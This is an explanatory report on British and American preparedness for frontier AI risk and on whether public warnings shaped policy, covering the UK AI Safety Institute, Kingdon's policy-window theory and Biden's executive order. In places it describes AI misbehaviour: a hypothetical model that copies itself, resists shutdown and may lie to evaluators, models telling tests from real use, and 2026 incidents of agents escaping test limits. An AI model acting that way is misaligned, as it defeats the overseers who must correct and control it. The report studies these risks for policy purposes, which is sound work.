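# How governments prepared for frontier AI risk, and whether public warnings shaped what they did

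## What preparedness means and how a warning can reach policy

Preparedness for frontier AI risk is the capacity a government builds in advance to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from severe harm involving the most capable AI systems. Since 2023 governments have created testing institutes and task forces, passed reporting laws and written emergency plans for this purpose. Much of that work came soon after a public warning or an incident. It is harder to tell whether the warnings did much to cause it, and doing so requires some terms from AI and disaster management and one theory from political science.

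### The systems and the risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, while a narrower one might only read X-rays. The most capable systems improve quickly, so a rule written for one year's leading models may cover ordinary ones two years later.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting social breakdown or human extinction. Lawmakers often use a much lower threshold. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) count an event as a catastrophe if it causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, and they note that California's 2025 law on frontier developers, Senate Bill 53, is consistent with this definition. A single bad industrial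 accident could meet that threshold, so "catastrophe" can mean very different things in a statute and in an open letter.

Three kinds of severe risk dominate the discussion: bioweapon misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) for the American research institute RAND, names all three.

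In biology, the fear is that a model could give someone with bad intentions and little training the laboratory know-how to work with a dangerous pathogen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out this kind of help to novices. It is unclear how far the difficulty of getting materials would still stop such a person.

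In a cyberattack, a criminal group could use an AI system to search a hospital network's software for flaws and write code to exploit them. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent (a system that acts with limited human oversight) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to find and patch flaws, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

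People could lose control of an AI system even if no user means harm. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a scenario in which a company, under pressure from competitors, hands much of its AI research to a new model, which speeds the work up about tenfold. The model becomes able to copy itself and resist shutdown. It seems helpful, but the evaluators don't believe they could tell if it were lying. Wasil and colleagues claim only that this scenario is plausible, which they think is enough to justify planning for it.

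People agree least about how to define loss of control. Broadly, it means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses nearly the same wording, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. On a plain reading, the definition in a United States Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader and would include a system that merely departs from its designers' rules.

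Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared these definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and worry that their vagueness invites false alarms. They propose three degrees instead. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control means permanent and maximal harm, such as extinction. The broad sense is probably the most useful for thinking about preparedness, because a government can do most while people can still regain control. A control incident is a smaller event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaches the limits its operators set. It may be a sign of worse to come without itself amounting to loss of control.

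Experts also disagree about how likely the severe cases are. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities such cases would require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) has a more urgent tone and, citing "some early signs", treats highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as an imminent concern.

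Government bodies that test frontier AI and advise on its risks, usually called AI safety institutes, have different mandates. South Korea's includes loss of control. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). The same paper gives a reason against adding loss of control to every mandate, which is that officials who overestimate it may neglect harms they could measure today.

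### What a prepared government would have

The standard definition of preparedness comes from disaster management. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines it as the knowledge and capacities that let governments and communities anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. The definition includes contingency plans, stockpiles and field exercises, and requires formal institutional, legal and budgetary capacities to support them. This requirement distinguishes preparedness from ad hoc preparation, which is put together for the occasion without a standing mandate, plan or budget. A task force that a minister assembles in a week may do excellent work but leave no capacity in place for the next emergency.

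AI preparedness divides into prevention, warning, response and recovery, much as China's four-phase emergency plan does. Zhang and colleagues compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes, and measures that limit losses after an incident to fire escapes.

To prevent harm, a government needs access to models before their release, staff who can test them, and some legal power to act on a bad result. It can easily have the access without the power. For example, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described a body that would test advanced models but would not be a regulator or be responsible for release decisions. Some prevention has little to do with AI companies. Firms that make DNA to order, for example, can screen for dangerous sequences whichever model the customer consulted. Prevention also includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training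 produces and that make the model work) from theft, because a thief can run the model out of reach of the developer and, largely, of the government.

Warning depends on somebody noticing trouble and knowing whom to tell. In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, some employees are alarmed but don't know which official to contact. Their proposed remedies include regular government interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline staffed by trained people, and auditors inside the companies, modeled on resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A prepared government would also have set a threshold that obliges it to act. When Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined the question for RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, no clear threshold existed for loss of control. Governments also can't rely on tests alone. Bengio and colleagues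 report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Response depends mostly on who decides and with what authority. A specific person needs the legal power to order, for example, a company to shut a system down or a data centre to disconnect, and needs to know about that power before an emergency. Wasil and colleagues recommend a dedicated emergency unit, a clear division of duties among agencies, and drills to expose gaps. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the most senior committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. A rehearsed plan can still fail for technical reasons. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not contain an AI system, and that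 containment may come too late if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

Recovery includes restoring computers from offline backups, distributing stockpiled medicines and changing the rules afterwards. For loss of control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. Recovery planning is very useful in the first kind of case, but only prevention and early warning can help with the second.

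How well these measures would work for AI is largely unknown. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on this, and most of their examples come from older kinds of disaster.

### From a warning to a measure

When evidence is thin, officials face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof leaves society exposed. A warning from someone who seems knowledgeable can then influence officials a great deal, but it is also easy to dismiss.

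A warning goes through several steps to become policy. Someone makes the warning with more or less candour, which means saying publicly how severe and how likely they believe the risk to be, and how uncertain they are. The public hears it, or officials do, perhaps in a briefing that the public never learns about. The issue gains salience, which means that people rank it higher against other issues. Salience is distinct from opinion, since a voter can believe AI is dangerous and still vote on rents. A proposal has to be ready, and someone in power has to act on it. The measure then lasts or lapses. A voluntary commitment, for example, is a promise by a developer that no law enforces, so the developer can drop it as quickly as it was made.

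A warning can fail at any of these links. It can also skip some, since officials who take a briefing seriously may act without any public concern. Policies can still fail after reaching the agenda, and Signé (2026) treats this as a separate puzzle in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*.

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how the links come together. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his model, in which problems, proposals and politics run as three separate "streams", each at its own pace. Kingdon rejected the orderly picture in which a policymaker spots a problem, officials work up the options and the policymaker picks the best one.

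Policymakers' attention shifts abruptly between problems, and they take seriously only a fraction of the many they could consider. Much depends on the frame, which is a way of describing an issue that defines what kind of problem it is and which remedies fit. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which people have seen as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a legal product that individuals are free to harm themselves with, and a public health epidemic. Each description points to a different policy.

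Specialists spend years drafting, circulating and softening proposals until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to adopt them. Advocates keep a proposal ready until a suitable problem arises, often not the one it was first written to solve. Political conditions change on a separate schedule, through elections, changes of government and shifts in officials' sense of the national mood.

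Large changes become possible when the three streams meet, during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. The people who bring them together are "policy entrepreneurs", whom he defined as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). They may be elected politicians or the heads of interest groups, and they need luck as well as persistence. Most windows close before anyone uses them. A summary of Kingdon's book in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, lists some reasons: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single alternative emerges.

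If Kingdon is right, a person who gives a warning has less control over what follows than they might hope. Suppose a scientist persuades a minister that advanced AI is dangerous. The minister will probably choose a proposal that already exists, perhaps for a testing body, even if the scientist wanted a licensing law that nobody had drafted. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers know a solution exists. So a warning without a proposal can lose their attention well before they are ready to choose a policy.

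A focusing event is a visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry, describes such events as sudden, rare and harmful. They reveal what could go wrong and mobilize people to demand a remedy, but many harmful events have no such effect. Kingdon thought that an event holds attention mainly when it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds". A warning that changes nothing in the year it is issued may therefore lead officials to treat an accident three years later as a failure of AI policy rather than a software fault.

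The multiple streams framework can lead to circular reasoning about AI policy. If a law passes soon after an alarming public letter, an analyst may assume that a policy window was open and that the letter opened it. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but counted only 334 as real applications. They also acknowledge the complaint that its users share a vocabulary without sharing definitions. Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether anyone can move beyond using the framework as a metaphor and identify the causal effect of its parts.

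### Telling a cause from a forerunner

A warning that precedes a policy may have caused it, sped it up slightly or made no difference. With AI, these possibilities are unusually hard to separate because warnings, new models and private lobbying tend to arrive together. A striking new model prompts researchers to speak out, as happened before the open letters of 2023. The same model alarms officials who try it and prompts company executives to lobby ministers, in meetings that may leave little public record. A policy decision can also lead to a warning, when a government that already intends to act invites experts to say publicly why it should.

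Tracing a decision through documents is the most direct way to sort this out. A researcher collects drafts, minutes, diaries and interviews, and looks for evidence that would exist under one explanation but not its rivals, such as a bill that copies a letter's wording. A plan dated before the letter is evidence that the idea didn't originate there. The method can show how a particular decision came about, but it covers one case at a time, and researchers have to treat officials' stated reasons with care. For example, the ministerial foreword to the British paper of 2023 opens by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", and the paper's introduction then cites experts who fear that humanity could lose control of advanced systems. A reader can't tell from the published text how much either the new product or the experts' warning influenced the minister.

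Statistical prediction over time works with long series of data. Suppose a researcher counts public warnings about AI each month ($W$) and hearings and bills in a legislature ($P$), and estimates

$$P_t = a + bP_{t-1} + cW_{t-1} + e_t$$

where $t$ is the month and $e$ is everything the equation leaves out. If $c$ is reliably above zero, last month's warnings help to predict this month's legislative activity, over and above what past activity predicts. That is better evidence than a single striking coincidence, and running the equation the other way round checks whether legislators' activity predicts warnings. It doesn't remove a common cause. If new models set off warnings within days and hearings within weeks, $c$ will come out positive even if no legislator ever read a warning. Adding model releases to the equation helps with that, but hardly anyone has a monthly count of private lobbying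 to add.

Randomized experiments address the problem of a common cause. Researchers randomly assign people to receive either a warning or something else, so the two groups are alike on average in every other way, including what they have heard about new models or from lobbyists. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference. Researchers can run such experiments on members of the public and sometimes on legislators or their staff. They usually measure a belief, a stated level of support or a reply to an email, often within minutes or days. They cannot randomly assign governments to hear a warning, so an experiment may establish an early step between warning and policy quite firmly but still leave open whether a given law would have passed without the warning.

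## How Britain built a government body to test frontier AI

Britain opened the world's first AI safety institute in November 2023, eight months after the same government published a policy that put off any specific rules for the most capable models. In the spring of 2023, two open letters from scientists and technology executives had warned of disaster. The letters may well have influenced who ran the institute and what it worked on. Other causes explain the government's remaining steps at least as well, and some of those causes predate both letters.

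### Years of warnings with little effect

In April 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, reported on the prospects for AI in Britain. Its members had discussed machines that far surpass human abilities, but they judged the real risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature", such as biased algorithms, threats to privacy and the market power of a few technology companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, treats the report as typical of its time. The committee also suggested that Britain hold a global summit on the ethics of AI in London by the end of 2019, but no such summit took place by then.

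Public warnings about extreme risk were common in those years. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger in the same year. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". Very little government action followed. The 2021 national AI strategy left catastrophic risk to a section at the end, as a subject for future work. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. It planned to have existing regulators oversee the uses of AI rather than regulate the technology itself.

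So almost a decade of warnings, some from famous people, had hardly affected British policy, which is a reason to doubt that the warnings of 2023 worked by themselves. The technology had changed by then. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister, and by early 2023 about 100 million people a month were using it.

Sunak's ministers kept to the old approach at first. In their March 2023 white paper, a statement of intended policy, they acknowledged that foundation models (large models that companies can adapt to many tasks) might not fit well into the existing system. But they thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" because early rules could stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI.

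### What the open letters moved

At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. They also asked governments for new regulators dedicated to AI, a strict certification system and rules on liability for harm AI causes.

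Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, soon referred to the letter in a debate on a data protection bill and argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 committee, predicted that the government's plan would amount to "toothless exhortation" by regulators, but neither speech changed the policy.

That spring, ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. They wanted it to secure "sovereign capabilities", roughly AI capacity that Britain controls for itself, and to spread the use of safe and reliable models through the economy. The economy was weak and Sunak was looking for growth. They based the taskforce's structure on that of the Covid-19 vaccine taskforce, which they regarded as a success. Ministers already spoke of Britain as a "standard bearer" for safety, but a reader of the announcement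 would have expected a body that helped Britain build and buy AI. The pause letter probably had little influence on the taskforce's funding or structure.

In May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Ritchie and colleagues, who rely on a journalist's 2024 account, the meeting covered how severe the risk to human existence was, and the executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three executives signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google to speak freely about AI risks. Since the statement came out at the end of May, Sunak had almost certainly heard the warning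 in private before it was published.

In June he announced a summit at Bletchley Park and said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The government also refocused the taskforce on safety, put Hogarth in charge and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

The summit has a weak link to the public letters. A Lords committee had proposed a summit five years earlier, three executives urged Sunak in person to hold one, and he wanted Britain to have a world role after leaving the European Union. The one-sentence statement didn't propose a summit or any other measure. It may have made the announcement easier to defend, because a leader who talks about extinction looks less eccentric once hundreds of experts have done the same, but this is a guess.

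The letters are more likely to have influenced Hogarth's appointment. He had signed the first one and written publicly against a rash pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work), adding that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". A government that only wanted to build national capacity would have had little reason to choose him. But he was also a technology entrepreneur, and a taskforce modelled on the one for vaccines arguably needed an entrepreneur, whatever he thought about extinction.

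The warnings best explain the taskforce's change of purpose. Britain's economic problems were much the same in June as in March, but talk of catastrophe had grown a great deal. The same three executives made the case to Sunak in a private meeting and signed the public statement, so it is hard to tell whether the statement affected this decision or the meeting alone would have been enough.

This is close to what Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts. By June the government already had a funded taskforce and an old idea for a summit, and it used both. The first letter's more demanding proposals, including the pause and the new regulator, had no such groundwork, and Sunak's government adopted none of them.

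### Sunak's speech and the Bletchley summit

In a speech at the Royal Society in October 2023, shortly before the summit, Sunak told the public that only the developers of frontier models were testing them, and that even the developers didn't fully understand what they had built. He said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

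After the summit, Peter Kyle, technology spokesman for the opposition Labour Party, said it was "not good enough" for the prime minister to refuse to rush after telling the public about "national security risks which could end our way of life". Kyle wanted binding requirements on the companies developing powerful AI.

Kyle argued that if a risk was grave enough to announce to the whole country, it should be grave enough to legislate for. Sunak had a decent answer, that a government should investigate a grave but poorly understood risk before legislating. His ministers made this case in the institute's founding paper, writing that a better understanding of the risks would inform the regulatory framework. But the argument gets weaker the longer the investigation runs without leading to a law.

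The summit went better than many had expected of a meeting that included both the United States and China. Some Conservatives had opposed inviting China, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. The 29 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, including both countries, recognised particular risks from frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments and developers also agreed to work together on testing models. The participants planned further summits and the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report.

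On 2 November, the summit's last day, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak committed to investing in it for the rest of the decade, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The press release also includes praise from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the same three executives who had met Sunak in May. The institute could not block the release of a model, which makes their support easier to understand. They probably would not have welcomed a licensing authority so warmly.

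In the founding paper, the UK government argued that only a state can run certain tests, such as checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. The institute would begin with four subjects: dangerous skills such as hacking, wider effects on society, the strength of developers' safeguards, and loss of control. To assess loss of control, testers would check whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to people's attempts to intervene. Companies would share information voluntarily, and the institute would not certify any model as safe.

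### How the institute works and what it depends on

Oliver Ilott, the institute's director, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, recalled in *Our First Year* that there was "no playbook" for such a body. In a year the institute evaluated 16 models and kept some of the results secret. It used three main methods. Automated tests with hundreds of questions gave a quick reading of a model's abilities. Specialists then probed the model in realistic scenarios, as an attacker might. The institute also ran controlled trials to measure whether a model's help made novices or students better at potentially harmful tasks.

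Ilott and Leung also present the institute as a response to warnings. They list the summit's conclusion that AI could cause catastrophic harm, a forecast from Britain's cyber agency and an appeal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and write that the government "responded" by launching the institute. This is weak evidence that the warnings led to the launch. The taskforce had already been building its team for four months when the summit reached its conclusion, and Ilott and Leung leave out that ministers first funded the taskforce to develop national capability.

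By January 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but told a journalist that this one moved "as quickly as a tech startup". To move that fast, the staff had to work around the civil service. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, describes rigid promotion rules and security checks that can shut out experts who haven't lived in Britain for long. The institute piloted a faster way of hiring, and Wallich and a colleague trained more than 400 civil servants in what frontier AI can do. He also warns that evaluations tend to lag behind deployment, and that some risks appear only once people are using a system.

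The British institute has had less trouble with funding than similar bodies elsewhere. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Access to models has been the institute's persistent weakness. By May 2024, according to Computer Weekly, MPs on the Commons science committee were worried by reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release. The companies had agreed to this testing at Bletchley, but only voluntarily. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should publicly name any developer that didn't submit its models. Without a new law, the government could do little more to penalise them.

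Later summits produced more promises of the same kind. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, and 28 international partners agreed that frontier AI should not have certain capabilities without suitable safeguards. China didn't sign the Seoul Declaration, but it did sign the 2025 Paris summit statement, which Britain and the United States refused to sign. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, reads Britain's refusal and the decision in February 2025 to rename the body the AI Security Institute as part of a sharp turn away from safety and towards American priorities. Ministers told MPs that the new name better described what the team had always done, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025).

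### The bill that didn't arrive

In February 2024 Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually want mandatory requirements for the most capable systems, but argued that existing regulators were enough for the time being. A different Lords committee also criticised the government that month, but for a narrow focus on safety that it said could make the country miss opportunities, according to Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024). Its members considered "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" exaggerated and wanted more attention to nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*.

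Labour won the general election that July. Its manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government repeated the promise, more vaguely, when it set out its plans for legislation. Around the institute's first anniversary, Ilott and Leung expected legislation to give it a basis in law, which would make it more independent, but the government never introduced the bill.

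Kyle was now the minister responsible. He had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man", but he spoke of treating technology companies with "humility" and "statecraft", since they spent more on innovation than the British state did. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, particularly from America. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, took nearly the same position as Sunak, writing that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate".

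Kyle had heard the warnings in both jobs, so he was no less informed about the risk when he changed his position. But in office he had to answer for economic growth and for relations with companies that could invest elsewhere. So it seems unlikely that a louder warning in 2024 or 2025 would have produced the bill by itself.

In his annual lecture in late 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of future risks from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Governments find it hard to dismiss a warning from someone in his position. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, used it to secure a debate on 8 January 2026. The campaign group ControlAI helped him with his speech. Parallel Parliament (2026) has the transcript of the debate.

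Peers from several parties asked what had happened to the promised legislation. Baroness Harding said the institute's scientists study what models currently do, but nobody was responsible for deciding what models should do. She suggested an inquiry like the one Mary Warnock led on embryo research from 1982 to 1984. That inquiry produced a 14-day limit on experiments, and the limit lasted 40 years.

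Lord Leong, answering for the government, took McCallum's warning seriously and cited the institute's tests and up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. But he said most AI should be regulated at the point of use, with a banking regulator, for example, handling AI in banking. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this would exempt developers of general systems. Leong replied that the government was still working out at what level to regulate, and that he personally doubted one bill could cover everything.

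Leong was right that a single bill would struggle to cover both speaking teddy bears and frontier models, but Labour had promised something much narrower. Point-of-use rules also leave an obvious gap on loss of control, because a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, before it has ordinary users or a sector regulator has anything to examine.

The government's answer had not changed by April. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, repeated the point-of-use policy in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written reply to a parliamentary question about independent safety assessments before developers build systems with dangerous offensive capabilities (Narayan, 2026). In the Lords on 4 June, a speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which had found the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel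 Parliament, 2026). Six months after McCallum's warning, it had given peers an occasion to press ministers and had changed how ministers described the problem, but it had not produced a law.

### New pressure in 2026

Two developments in the summer of 2026 made the institute's position look more precarious. The first concerned Britain's access to foreign technology. In July the Commons science committee reported that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies". Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that researchers told MPs Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. American export controls had also recently forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models temporarily.

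In September, journalists reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute disclosed that Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, Narayan announced that British scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last. A British law could oblige a company operating in Britain to hand over a model for testing, but it might not fully secure access, because a company under contrary orders from Washington would have to disobey one government or the other.

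The second development was a series of control incidents, which began in July when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. On 4 September members of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for an update in a letter (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) to Narayan, whom the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promoted to attend Cabinet as minister for AI. Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called that month for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In a letter to the business committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

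He gave slightly more detail on 12 October. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government was planning changes to legislation and new work on incident response. It would act mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the Lords, which ministers might amend so that organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses. Officials would also expand two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems.

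In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even the duty to report incidents might apply only to their victims, such as a hospital or power company. Her criticism still looked fair in December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described a bill that would toughen rules for essential services and data centres and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Those duties would be useful in a cyberattack, but they would not give the government's AI testing body a right to test models.

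Meanwhile, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had taken evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had left over safety concerns, and then from the companies and the institute. It announced a longer inquiry the next day. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) listed whistleblowers' testimony, resignations and warnings from security officials as the background. The committee itself linked its inquiry to public warnings, which is better evidence of their influence than timing alone, though an inquiry is a much smaller step than a law.

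In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's expertise but said voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the state and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They listed ten gaps in all, including weak protection for whistleblowers and no agreed definition of unacceptable harm.

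A House of Commons select committee recommended an AI safety bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator with powers to halt dangerous work (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the rules. The institute's scientists could then keep working closely with developers without also having to punish them, though the committee may not have had this advantage in mind.

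Twelve days later the institute gave its own public warning. Its directors wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and Burnham read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The directors believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that they also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

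Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wanted countries to agree that people must stay in control of AI systems, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check the developers' work. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, and credited Narayan with improving everyone's understanding of the issues.

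It is much easier to see how the warning reached the prime minister here than in 2023, but the letter was not the only possible cause of his response. The week before, a cyberattack that Burnham believed had used AI tools had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, and the letter is dated the next day. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham also asked the institute to publish the letter, so he may already have decided what he wanted to announce.

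Even so, the alarm of 2023 had probably helped to turn the body that issued the warning towards safety. The most important effect of that alarm may have come later, when another prime minister had technical staff of his own to ask. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, but British law still did not require them to accept it.

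## How United States policy was made, withdrawn and remade

For less than fifteen months, the United States required AI developers to tell the government about their most capable models, something Britain has never done. President Joe Biden imposed the requirement by executive order in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. By the autumn of 2026, Trump's officials were asking the same companies to report problems voluntarily, and a few states had passed laws imposing duties on frontier developers.

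### The commission of 2021

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence told Congress that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Congress had created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commissioners mainly feared falling behind China. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI by 2025, and they called for more chip factories at home and $32 billion a year of public money for non-military AI research. They also asked for better testing of military AI and a public statement that only a human may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Losing control of a general-purpose model was not among their main concerns, so their idea of being prepared was closer to being competitive than to being ready for an emergency.

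Congress put many of the commission's proposals into its annual defence bills, and in 2022 it approved subsidies for chip factories. By then a global chip shortage had led many others to support the subsidies, so they can't be credited to the commission alone. The commission also influenced later policy through its members. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House, and in 2022 he became head of RAND, the research institute whose staff later helped with the executive order.

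### What Biden required of developers

Congress considered AI at length in 2023 without passing a law on frontier models. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" for senators. The forums led to a report that emphasised funding, while bills on election deepfakes and high-risk systems stalled. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy, arguing that it left the press and public with little understanding of why a law was needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg had opposed the closed meetings from the start, and they don't show that open meetings would have changed any votes. Without a new law, Biden had to use powers he already held.

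President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its opening section lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition before national security. Most of the order dealt with these ordinary harms. The part on frontier AI was short, but it alone put a new duty on the developers of the largest models.

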